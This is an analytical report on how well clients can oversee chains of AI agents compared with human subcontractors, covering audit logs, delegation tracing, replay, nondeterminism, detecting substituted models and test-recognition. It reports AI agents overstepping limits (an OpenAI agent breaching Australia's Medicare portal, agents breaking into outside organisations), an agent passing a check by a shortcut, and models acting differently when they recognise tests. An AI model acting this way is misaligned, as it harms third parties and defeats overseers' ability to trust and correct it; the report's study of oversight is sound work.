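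Professional duty seems to help up to a point. In the factory audits, better-trained teams recorded more violations. But many of the Gujarat auditors filed false readings under the old system, even though they had relevant degrees and official certificates. Firms with the same training and duties reported more truthfully once the plants they audited no longer paid them.

Finally, human work is slow enough for a client to step in. The average clothing order in the middleman's data had 110 days between order and delivery date, and the middleman's inspectors came during production so that the factory could still correct defects. Victims of fraud also have time to step in, although they rarely use it well. The typical case ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds detected within six months and $1,115,000 for those that lasted more than five years. Surveillance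 and monitoring caught frauds after a median of six months, compared with 24 months when the victim first heard from the police.

### Where human chains are weak and where they are strong

On this evidence, a client struggles to **see what each party did** beyond the first contractor. More than a third of the clothing orders went to factories the buyer hadn't approved, and auditors often reported what suited whoever was paying them. Tips make up for some of this, but the client can't get one on demand.

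A client's ability to **find out why** something went wrong is moderate. The insurer can ask a typist whether the scan was bad or her supervisor told her to guess, and she may answer truthfully. The middleman's inspectors learned where the clothes were by asking. Answers become less reliable when somebody could lose money or a job over them, which is usually when the client most wants them.

**Testing what would have happened otherwise** is the weakest of the five. The engineering colleges could repeat a reading because the plant was still running ten days later. Nobody can have a typist repeat the same afternoon with the same pile of letters and only the scan changed. The insurer can give the letter to a second typist, but this tests the letter, and the insurer learns little about the first typist. Researchers can experiment on a whole system of oversight, but the Gujarat experiment took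 two years and a regulator's help, and its 473 plants were too few to test the four changes separately.

A client that knows who is doing the work has fairly strong power to **stop** it. The client can cancel an order or end a contract, and a regulator can go further. In the year before the experiment, the Gujarat regulator had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten. But a buyer that doesn't know which factory is doing the work has to stop its supplier and hope that the work stops further down the chain.

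Human chains are strongest at holding someone answerable. Some of the famous retailers whose clothes were in Rana Plaza paid compensation to victims' families, although the major brands producing there said they had ordered nothing from its factories. Short and colleagues report that many global retailers also signed a binding agreement to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to make their Bangladeshi suppliers' factories safer. Both came only after more than a thousand deaths and intense public pressure. In ordinary fraud cases there is usually a person to dismiss or prosecute, and victims referred 54% of the ACFE cases to law enforcement. However, most victims did not get their money back. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* gives ACFE figures showing that 56% of victims recovered nothing, 29% recovered part of their loss and 15% recovered all of it.

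Premise 6 is therefore largely right about records and reruns. It is less convincing about stopping, because a client that knows its subcontractors often has weeks or months to act. It also leaves out witnesses who come forward without being asked. They expose more known frauds than internal audit and management review combined.

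## Complete records of what agents did

Clients of human subcontractors often don't know who did the work, let alone how. According to Premise 1, there is a complete record of what agents do, and this is largely true for an agent that the insurer runs itself. But a record is useful only if it contains more than saved text and someone reads it.

### What a full trace contains

If the insurer wants a full trace of its claims agent, the harness can save the model's input and output text at each step, along with the tool the agent used, the exact request, the result and the time. If the insurer rents the model, it can save all of this except any reasoning text that the AI company withholds.

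In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) set out what such a record needs before an auditor can rely on it. It should contain enough detail to reconstruct each action. An entry for a database query, for example, is of little use without the query and the answer. The record should also include unsuccessful steps. Suppose an agent drafts an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. An auditor who sees only the final email can't tell a run in which nothing was blocked from an attempt to get around the check. Nian and colleagues report that current tools rarely record retries, approvals and handoffs as identifiable stages.

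When several agents work on a task, someone also has to join their records. Engineers already do this for ordinary software with a method called distributed tracing. The program that starts a job creates a trace identifier, and every program it calls copies the identifier into its own records. Each step also records its own number and the number of the step that called it. Anyone who collects the records can then arrange the steps as a tree. In the insurer's chain, the top step would be "assess this claim", with "extract the fields" below it and "read the handwritten page" at the bottom. The insurer would see that a letter dated 8 March went into the bottom step and the date 3 March came out.

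The tree shows which step called which, but not who authorised each step. To show that, each entry needs to identify the agent (down to the particular copy), the person or service it was working for, and the task its permission came from. The task is often the hardest of these to work out afterwards.

### Correct logs that leave the question open

In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) use "delegation" to mean a lasting permission that a person or service gives an agent for a task. An agent can work under several delegations at once. They prove that an investigator cannot, in general, work out from ordinary logs which actions belonged to which delegation.

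In a worked example, one agent takes five actions for one user within a short time: it reads a document, searches a chat channel, reads a second document, posts a draft summary in the channel and writes a report. Every log entry is correct. An investigator who groups the entries by time counts one task. Grouping them by tool gives two tasks, and grouping them by trace identifier gives five, because each action started a new trace. The logs give no basis for choosing between these counts.

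For the general proof, take any set of logged actions and two delegations, d₁ and d₂. Assign a subset S of the actions to d₁ and the rest to d₂, and then do the same with a different subset S′. If the entries don't include the delegation, the log is identical in both cases, so nobody can get back from the log to the assignment. There are 2⁵ − 2 = 30 ways to divide five actions between two delegations so that each has at least one, and all 30 fit the same log. (An earlier illustration in the paper doesn't work, because its two groupings pick out the same three actions, but the proof doesn't need it.)

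This is almost obvious, since a log can't show what nobody recorded, and real entries often contain other clues, such as the claim number on most of the documents that the insurer's agent opens. But the agent might be working on two claims from the same customer, one approved for payment and one still undecided, when it opens her bank details. Whether it should have opened them depends on which claim it was working on, and the database log records only the agent, the customer and the time.

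Trace identifiers don't solve this, because they link actions by what triggered them, which doesn't always match the permission they were taken under. Under one delegation, an agent may run several searches in parallel, retry one an hour later and start a helper agent in another system, which can leave many unconnected traces. A single trace can also contain actions under two delegations, if an agent hands on part of its task with narrower permissions.

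Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway, a piece of software between the agents and their tools. It creates an identifier when somebody delegates a task and attaches it to every tool call under that delegation. If an agent delegates further, the gateway gives the new delegation its own identifier and records the parent, so an investigator can retrieve everything that happened under the original task, including what later agents did. When the gateway can't tell which delegation a call belongs to, it writes "unknown" instead of leaving a gap. The gateway doesn't need to save prompts or documents. In a small test, it added 247 bytes to each entry and delayed 95% of calls by less than 0.3 milliseconds.

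They also simulated 100,000 agents working for 10,000 users to test how well ordinary methods recover a delegation's actions. Grouping by trace identifier recovered only 6% of a typical delegation's actions when tasks involved parallel searches across several tools, and 4% when tasks involved many retries. In a third simulation, in which agents passed work to each other, the same method recovered all of a typical delegation's actions, because each delegation happened to leave one connected trace.

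Mishra and Sharad work at Splunk, which sells log-analysis software. They chose conditions that would strain the older methods, so the percentages don't measure how often real investigations fail. Their own method scores perfectly by design, but only on calls that pass through the gateway. Still, the remedy looks easy for an organisation that runs all its agents, provided it installs the gateway beforehand, since nobody can add the missing identifiers later.

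### Measuring whether a record is good enough

Nian and colleagues break auditability down into five questions, each with its own measures.

| Question | What Nian and colleagues measure | How the insurer's record could fail |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record, and share of the necessary details for each | The record has a handoff to the document agent but not the file that went with it |
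| In what context? | Share of stages, such as retries and approvals, that the record covers | The agent read the page twice and kept one result, but only that result is in the record |
| Did it follow the rules? | Share of rules that an auditor can check from the record | The log has no field for approvals |
| Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain from the user to the service that acted | The record names the vendor but not the handwriting reader |
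| Can anyone trust the record? | A four-level scale, from no protection to digital signatures | An administrator can edit the log without leaving a sign |

In this scheme, an auditor checking a rule can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record doesn't show which. Suppose the insurer forbids its agent to send medical pages to outside companies without a person's approval. If the log has no field for approvals, the auditor can't check this rule, no matter how many entries the log contains. Someone therefore has to decide, before the agent starts work, which questions an investigator might ask.

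Nian and colleagues tested whether good records are practical using Aegis, a program that checks every tool call before it runs and saves the call, its result and its decision about the call. Aegis delayed calls by a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Its records could be used to answer four of the five questions well, but the one about responsibility only partly, because they showed which agent made a call but not the full chain of delegation that led to it.

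Nian and colleagues concede that all their evidence comes from tools they built and from open-source projects, and that they haven't fully audited a working system. They also can't say what score would be good enough. Their evidence supports premise 1 better for a single agent's actions than for a chain of agents, and a client with subcontractors mostly needs records of the whole chain.

### Reading what the agents did

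The logs of agents' work can be long. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, Data & Society research institute, July 2026) describes a case in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five agents, which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the log ran to 7,230 words. Processing an insurance claim could easily produce a longer log.

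The record of what an agent did can be worth reading even when its result passes a check. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory testing agents on routine analyses, one of which was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. With a less typical fly, the same shortcut would have given a wrong result.

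The scientists knew what a sound analysis looks like, and they had time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at the University of Washington and Microsoft Research, covers a more ordinary situation. It reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. The agent's trace contains a plan, a description of each action and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who knew something about agents.

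In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs and could step in at any time. Together, participant and agent got a pizza order wrong in one of nine completed attempts, a list of recipes in five of ten, and the savings from annual aquarium passes in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

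In the second study, participants judged an agent's finished answers using one of three kinds of summary, and could also open the full trace. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. However, each kind of summary was used with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

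For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the requirements and assumptions directly to the trace and compared this new display with the plain one. Each participant judged eight answers, four with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. They judged 73% correctly with the plain display and 77% with the new one, a difference that could easily be chance with so few people. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came entirely from accepting more of the right ones. The new display helped people find errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But people who missed an error were more confident with the new display than with the plain one, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

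These are small studies, and none compares checking an agent's work with checking a person's. The participants may have done better than a busy clerk would, because they knew some answers might be wrong and many redid the task themselves. A claims specialist, though, might do better on claims than they did. The agent in the third study ran on GPT-5, a model from 2025, and newer agents probably make fewer mistakes. That wouldn't necessarily help the reader, because Passi and Singh warn that people become complacent about a system that is nearly always right.

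Even at the speed of the third study, just under four minutes per answer, an insurer with 10,000 claims a day would need about 80 people to read every trace, so it would do better to read a sample. If 1% of claims contain an error and the insurer reads 500 traces chosen at random, the sample should contain about five errors, of which it would recognise two or three at the rate in that study. That is enough to suggest a problem, but not to protect a particular customer. The engineering colleges in Gujarat also relied on a random sample, but they had to revisit each plant within days. The insurer has an advantage over those checking human work because it can choose its sample months later, when it knows from a complaint what to look for.

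### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia in 2026 is a good case for judging how useful a complete record is if nobody reads it. On 18 June, OpenAI had an internal agent research public spending on medicine as part of a test. The agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved files that weren't public. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

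OpenAI had records of the agent's run, but nobody there seems to have noticed the breach for weeks. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The team found the breach while reviewing billions of test and training runs. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that OpenAI had started this review only after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests that staff could have acted earlier in that case too.

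Once somebody looked, the record was good enough for OpenAI to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the agent had obtained a list of files, read parts of some internal ones, and created a small test file. Few companies could reconstruct in that much detail what a human contractor did on one morning two months earlier.

Services Australia had the portal's own logs but hadn't noticed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company hadn't written to the agency. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the government's investigation will also examine why its systems missed the breach. Once the agency knew what to look for, its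 staff searched the logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI said. So a second record that the agent's operator doesn't control is valuable even if nobody first spots the problem there.

OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. It had known about the breach for at least four weeks by then, and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The email went to an inbox for public tips, which also received hoaxes and was checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. Staff opened it the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI should have informed the people affected much sooner, even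 with partial information.

The trace therefore went unread for up to eight weeks, and OpenAI then took at least four more to share what it had learned. A better log wouldn't have shortened either delay. The typical fraud in ACFE's cases went undetected for a year, so eight weeks isn't slow by human standards. But this is a single case, and OpenAI found it in a search prompted by a different incident.

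Reading the records is also expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using its own models and about 7,000 dedicated processors. OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. Few companies that deploy agents could afford such a large search, though most would have less data to review. A search of that size is possible only if models read the records, and somebody then has to check how much the models miss.

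Anthropic, a rival AI company, also reported breaches late. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). At the Australian hearing, Anthropic said it was not aware of any incidents involving Australian government websites. This may well be true, but the government has to take it largely on trust because Anthropic holds the traces.

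Services Australia hadn't hired OpenAI's agent, but it knew about as much about that agent as the insurer knows about the handwriting reader. Like the insurer, it had records of what entered and left its own systems, and had to wait for the agent's operator to examine the rest and report what it found.

### Where the records stop

The insurer's trace of the letter stops at the vendor, and any record of the later steps belongs to other companies. Nian and colleagues describe how the records of such a chain become incomplete. One agent gives a task to another, which uses a third party's tool to call an outside service. The second agent's log contains the call but not that the first agent started the task, so an investigator can't tell on whose behalf the call was made.

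Neither tracing nor Mishra and Sharad's gateway fixes this without help from the other companies. The insurer can put its identifier into the metadata of an A2A message, but the vendor must then copy the identifier into its own records and pass it on to the handwriting reader, whose owner must do the same. If one company leaves it out, the records on either side of the gap may be hard to match even if they are all accurate.

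Investigators can sometimes recover a little of what agents did without logs. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, which lets someone with the right key tell which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. Its accuracy in identifying the agents fell below 25% when all agent identifiers were removed. Each operator would also have to build in the signal beforehand, and it's hard to see how the signal could survive in an output as short as a date.

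Suppose a chain involves four vendors, and each one supplies usable records 80% of the time when a client asks. (The 80% is an invented figure.) If the vendors succeed or fail independently, the client can reconstruct the whole chain with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41,

or about 41% of the time. With two vendors the figure would be 64%. To reconstruct a chain of four 80% of the time, the client would need each vendor to deliver about 95% of the time.

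This result depends heavily on the assumption that the vendors' failures are independent. If all four vendors fail on the same requests, perhaps because they all use one logging service that deletes old records, the client gets the complete chain 80% of the time. If no two vendors ever fail on the same request, the figure drops to 20%. Both figures, like the one that assumes independence, are consistent with 80% per vendor, so a client that checks its vendors one at a time can't tell which applies.

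Vendors may also fail to provide records more often in a dispute than they do on average. They have little reason to refuse records of routine work, but more reason to refuse records that could show they owe somebody money. If each vendor provides its records only 50% of the time in a dispute, the client gets records for the whole chain only about 6% of the time. For this reason, Passi and Singh argue that access to records shouldn't depend on "vendor goodwill after something goes wrong".

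The client doesn't always need records from the whole chain. To find the misread date, the insurer needs them from only two companies, the vendor and the handwriting reader's owner. But it can learn that the second company exists only from the vendor's records. If those are missing or leave out the handoff, the insurer won't know whom to ask, even if the second company has a perfect trace and would share it.

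## Replaying and rerunning an agent's work

Even a complete record shows only what happened. According to premise 2, someone can also run the recorded work again, which would let the insurer test an explanation of the misread date. People use the word "replay" for three different activities:

- **Reading the record back.** An investigator goes through the saved trace step by step, like security-camera footage, without running the agent.
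- **Exact replay.** The investigator starts the agent from the same state with the same inputs, and gets the same run again.
- **Counterfactual rerun.** The investigator changes one thing, such as the quality of the scan, and runs the task again to see whether the result changes.

Only a counterfactual rerun, in which something is changed, shows what caused a result. An exact replay would produce 3 March again, and the insurer still wouldn't know why. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) states in its title that finding the cause requires running the alternative, not just reasoning about it.

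An operator can rerun an agent on the same task with no memory of its first attempt by restoring any notes it kept to the state they were in before that attempt. There is no human equivalent, because a typist who gets the same letter again remembers her first attempt and can probably guess why it has come back.

### Finding the step that caused the error

*Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines a counterfactual rerun for several agents working together. The investigator keeps the recorded run up to a certain step, replaces the action at that step with the correct one, and lets the agents and their environment continue from there. The decisive step is the earliest one where such a correction turns failure into success, and the agent that acted at that step is responsible.

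Suppose the insurer ran every agent in its chain. It could change the handwriting reader's output from 3 March to 8 March and rerun the later steps. The claims agent would then find that the policy was in force and pay the claim, so the error seems to lie with the handwriting reader. But the document agent had chosen that reader earlier. If it should have chosen a better one, correcting that choice also gets the claim paid, and the document agent becomes responsible.

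The definition assumes that somebody knows the ideal action at every step, but people can disagree about what that action is. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that, for this reason, a failed run can have several plausible causes. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests diagnoses by rerunning the task, and it gives credit for any change that works, even one that doesn't address the earliest cause. The insurer could also have saved the claim at the last step by having its own agent ask the customer to confirm the date. A rerun doesn't establish who was responsible for preventing the failure, even when it shows what would have helped.

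Chance also makes a single rerun hard to interpret. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the reader gets this letter's date wrong in 40 of 100 runs with the original scan and in 4 of 100 with a cleaner one. The scan then matters a great deal. But an investigator who ran the letter only once with the cleaner scan and got the right date would learn very little, because the original scan also gives the right date 60% of the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore runs a step many times and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Its evidence comes from artificial cases in which the true cause was known.

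When a long task is rerun after an edit to the agent's context, later steps may also differ for reasons unrelated to the edit. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) therefore tests the edit at a single decision point instead of rerunning the whole task.

### What an exact replay needs

To reproduce a run exactly, an operator has to keep six things the same:

1. **The weights.** The operator needs the same version of the model, not just one with the same name.
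2. **The prompt.** This means all the text the model took in, including standing instructions and notes from earlier tasks.
3. **The sampling seed.** At each step, a model gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random. The seed is the number that fixes these draws.
4. **The numerical behaviour of the hardware.** Small rounding differences can change which token comes next.
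5. **The tool responses.** If the agent looked up a policy in March, it has to get the March answer again.
6. **The state of every other agent.** This includes what each one had in its notes and the order in which their messages arrived.

An organisation that runs everything in-house can save most of this if it plans ahead. In an exact replay, the software can simply give the agent the recorded tool responses. In a counterfactual rerun, the agent may make a query it didn't make the first time, so there is no recorded response to give it. The insurer then needs a working copy of its policy database as it stood in March. It also has to disconnect anything that affects the outside world, or the rerun may send the customer a second refusal.

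### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. When an operator sets it to zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Even then, the same prompt often gives different answers, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when it is added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a graphics chip gives exactly the same result when it repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, and that producing text with a language model involves no operation that depends on which of the chip's cores finishes first. This contradicts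 a common explanation for why reruns of a model can differ, which was that the cores finish, and so add numbers, in an unpredictable order.

The main cause is how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up long sums. The arithmetic behind the insurer's letter may therefore be slightly different on a busy afternoon than at night. This usually doesn't change the answer. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that choice.

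Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were identical in every answer. The answers first differed at the 103rd token, where Feynman's birthplace was given as "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in the other 8.

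The remedy is to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new kernels are slower, though Thinking Machines Lab hadn't put much effort into making them fast. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 with the new kernels, or 42 after an improvement to one of them.

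Results can still change with the hardware or the software version. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of graphics chips can alter a model's responses. The effect is strongest in models that reason at length before answering, because a small early rounding difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

Operators can now get repeatable output from standard software, but they have to turn it on. SGLang, an open-source program for running models, added a deterministic mode based on the new kernels, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *CoRun* (2026) reports that SGLang and its rival vLLM can still give batch-dependent answers by default, and that the deterministic alternative is slower. It proposes a method with less overhead, which pads batches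 to the same shape. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when only one of eleven requests on a server needed a repeatable answer, total output fell by 56%, because all eleven had to use the slower kernels. This slowdown may be why operators mostly use deterministic modes for debugging and verification.

An insurer that turns on deterministic mode after a complaint may not be able to reproduce the original run, which used the ordinary arithmetic. To guarantee an exact replay, it would have to run every claim in the slower deterministic mode, which isn't worth it for most investigations. The trace already contains the text up to the step in question, so the investigator can start there and run the next step many times. Kim and Eisler argued that the distribution of answers is what has to stay the same, and it does as long as nobody changes the model. A client that rents its model can't control batches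 or chips, but it can rerun steps in the same way while the AI company keeps that version available.

### When a vendor's model changes

If the agent belongs to a vendor, the insurer can send the letter again, but it can't restore the earlier versions of the vendor's prompts, notes and databases, or of the handwriting reader the vendor uses. If the date comes back as 8 March this time, that could be chance, or the vendor may have fixed the problem, changed its subcontractor or moved to a newer model.

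Changes of this kind seem to be fairly common. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer a model to paying customers. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the log probabilities of the first output token, which show how likely the model was to produce each of its top candidates. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, where a customer might expect the most stability, and none occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

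The researchers had no independent way to confirm most of the changes, and their method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. They wrote to some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two replied that they couldn't share details.

The method is cheap and very sensitive, but only 23% of the endpoints accessible on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It uses prompts on which two tokens are almost tied, so that even at temperature zero the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. These near-ties spoil exact replay, but they are useful for detecting changes because even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two answers disappears.

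They watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because this also hid the first token.

Some changes are accidental. Chauvin and Lalanne's paper also mentions faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that worsened some Claude models' answers. Nobody identified the faults for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

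These methods need a baseline from before the change, so the insurer would have to start monitoring before anything went wrong. They also need direct access to the model, but the insurer sends its letters to a document agent that returns three fields, which leaves little room for test prompts.

### Detecting a substituted model

A provider can also advertise one model and run a cheaper one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried out tests a customer could use to detect this. Many of their trials involved a quantised model, a copy that stores its weights with less precision and costs less to run.

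| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the model's style | About 50% accuracy between a model and its quantised copy, which is no better than guessing. Earlier work had reached about 98% between different models |
| Ask the model what it is | It usually names its family and developer, but correct answers about its size or precision came less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction to claim another identity often worked |
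| Compare many answers with the genuine model's (model equality testing) | No better than chance when only 20% of answers came from the quantised copy |
| Run a standard benchmark | Too close to tell apart: one Llama model scored 88.4% on school mathematics and its quantised copy 87.5% |
| Compare answers word for word at temperature zero | Answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy, so this test would accuse honest providers |
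| Compare log probabilities with a reference copy | The strongest of these tests, but the provider has to supply them and the customer needs its own copy of the model |

A dishonest provider can also recognise likely test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test was reliable against a provider determined to cheat, and suggested using hardware that can prove which model ran.

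The company TokenRhythm Technologies has since published a stronger test, *API-TAIL* (2026). Honest providers run the same model with different settings and hidden prompts, which tend to shift all the answers together. If a provider secretly sends some requests to another model, only those answers look odd. *API-TAIL* therefore measures how surprising each answer would be coming from the advertised model, adjusts for the overall shift, and counts the answers that still stand out.

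In TokenRhythm's trials, the customer sent 200 requests and the provider answered 10% of them with a substitute model. API-TAIL detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and settings. On 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest, it raised a false alarm at most 7% of the time. TokenRhythm also adjusted two older tests, including model equality testing, to tolerate honest differences in settings. After that adjustment, neither detected substitution when it affected 10% of requests.

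API-TAIL can still miss a substitute that is closely related to the advertised model. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with ordinary settings, the test caught none of the cases in which 10% of the answers came from the substitute and only 7% of those in which 25% did. When the substitute was another provider's copy of that release, the test caught 69% of the cases at 10%. The test also requires the advertised model's weights, so customers can't use it on models whose weights are secret.

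Complete swaps are easier to catch. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which are unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. They tested 24 endpoints from three resellers by fingerprinting, which sends a model chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed the test. One model that scored 84% on medical exam questions through its official service scored about 37% through the resellers. In a trial where Zhang and colleagues knew which model was running, fingerprinting missed 5% of swaps and model equality testing missed about 19%.

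Model equality testing did much better here than in the API-TAIL trials, partly because the substitute answered every request instead of one in ten. The failure rate among these resellers is weak evidence about ordinary vendors, since most of the services that Zhang and colleagues identified don't disclose who runs them. Zhang and colleagues also caution that an endpoint that passes today may run another model next week.

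All of these tests need either a named model to compare with or direct access to the running model. An agent's A2A card doesn't name its model, so unless the vendor discloses it elsewhere, the insurer has no named model to compare with.

### How many reruns it takes

A client that can't see inside the vendor's system can still send it many tasks and count what comes back. Suppose an agent shows some unwanted behaviour in a fraction q of its runs, and the runs are independent. The probability that one run doesn't show it is 1 − q, and the probability that none of n runs shows it is (1 − q)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the client needs

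(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − q) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q).

If the behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, this is 298.07, so the client needs 299 runs. At 0.1% the client needs 2,995 runs, and at one in 100,000 it needs nearly 300,000. For small q, the number of runs needed is roughly 3 divided by q.

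For an insurer with 10,000 claims a day, 2,995 test letters is a manageable number. If all of them come back correct, the insurer can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, but not that it is zero. A fault in 0.1% of claims would affect about ten customers a day.

Repeated runs can easily fail to be independent. If the vendor stores its answer to a letter and returns the stored copy each time, 299 requests amount to one run. The right test also depends on what the 1% refers to. If a reader misreads any letter 1% of the time, the insurer will probably catch this by sending one letter 299 times. But if the reader always misreads one customer in a hundred because of the way that customer writes, the insurer needs letters from 299 different people.

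To find out whether a cleaner scan helps, the insurer has to compare the error rates with the old and new scans, because it can't tell from a single error what caused it. If the true rates are 2% with the old scan and 1% with the new one, it needs about 2,300 runs with each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The vendor also has to leave its system unchanged until all the runs are done.

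### Models that recognise a test

These calculations assume that the agent behaves the same way in a test as in real use. That isn't certain, because models can often tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts of AI systems at work came from tests or from real use. It used 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use.

They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three families of commercial models the newest did best. These results may partly reflect how the transcripts were made. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a real-use transcript looked depended partly on which model had written it, and they could only partly correct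 for this.

The study measures whether models can recognise a test when someone asks them to. It doesn't show that they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Li and colleagues do cite evidence that some models consider it unprompted. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which a model's safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal activity linked to recognising tests.

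This is probably a small problem for the misread date, because a reader that struggles with handwriting will struggle in a test too, and the insurer can make its test letters look like ordinary post. It is a bigger problem when the insurer is testing whether an agent would open files it doesn't need or hide a mistake. An agent that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass all 2,995 runs and still misbehave in more than 0.1% of real cases, and more runs of the same test wouldn't reveal the misbehaviour.

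An operator that runs its agent in-house can make a test more realistic by restarting the agent from the middle of a real, recorded case. The agent then gets the same text as it did the first time, except for whatever the operator changes. A client using a vendor's agent can only send new work and try to make it look real to both the agent and the vendor.

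## Inspecting the inside of a model

The insurer could learn from reruns that a bad scan makes the handwriting reader misread more dates, but not what happens inside the model when it misreads one. If the model reads a smudged 8 as a 3 and confidently outputs 3 March, there might still be some internal sign that the digit is unclear. The operator could then use that sign to send doubtful letters to a person. This won't work if the model processes the smudged 8 exactly like a well-written 3. Premise 3 is that someone can look inside the model and find out whether such a sign exists.

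### Weights, activations and written reasoning

A large model has billions of weights, which stay the same from one letter to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular input, so an investigator who wants to know about one letter looks mainly at them. For every token, each layer of the model computes a list of perhaps several thousand activations, which the next layer uses.

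Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is output rather than a direct view of the model's thinking. The model produces it one token at a time, like the answer, and it can leave out things that affected the answer.

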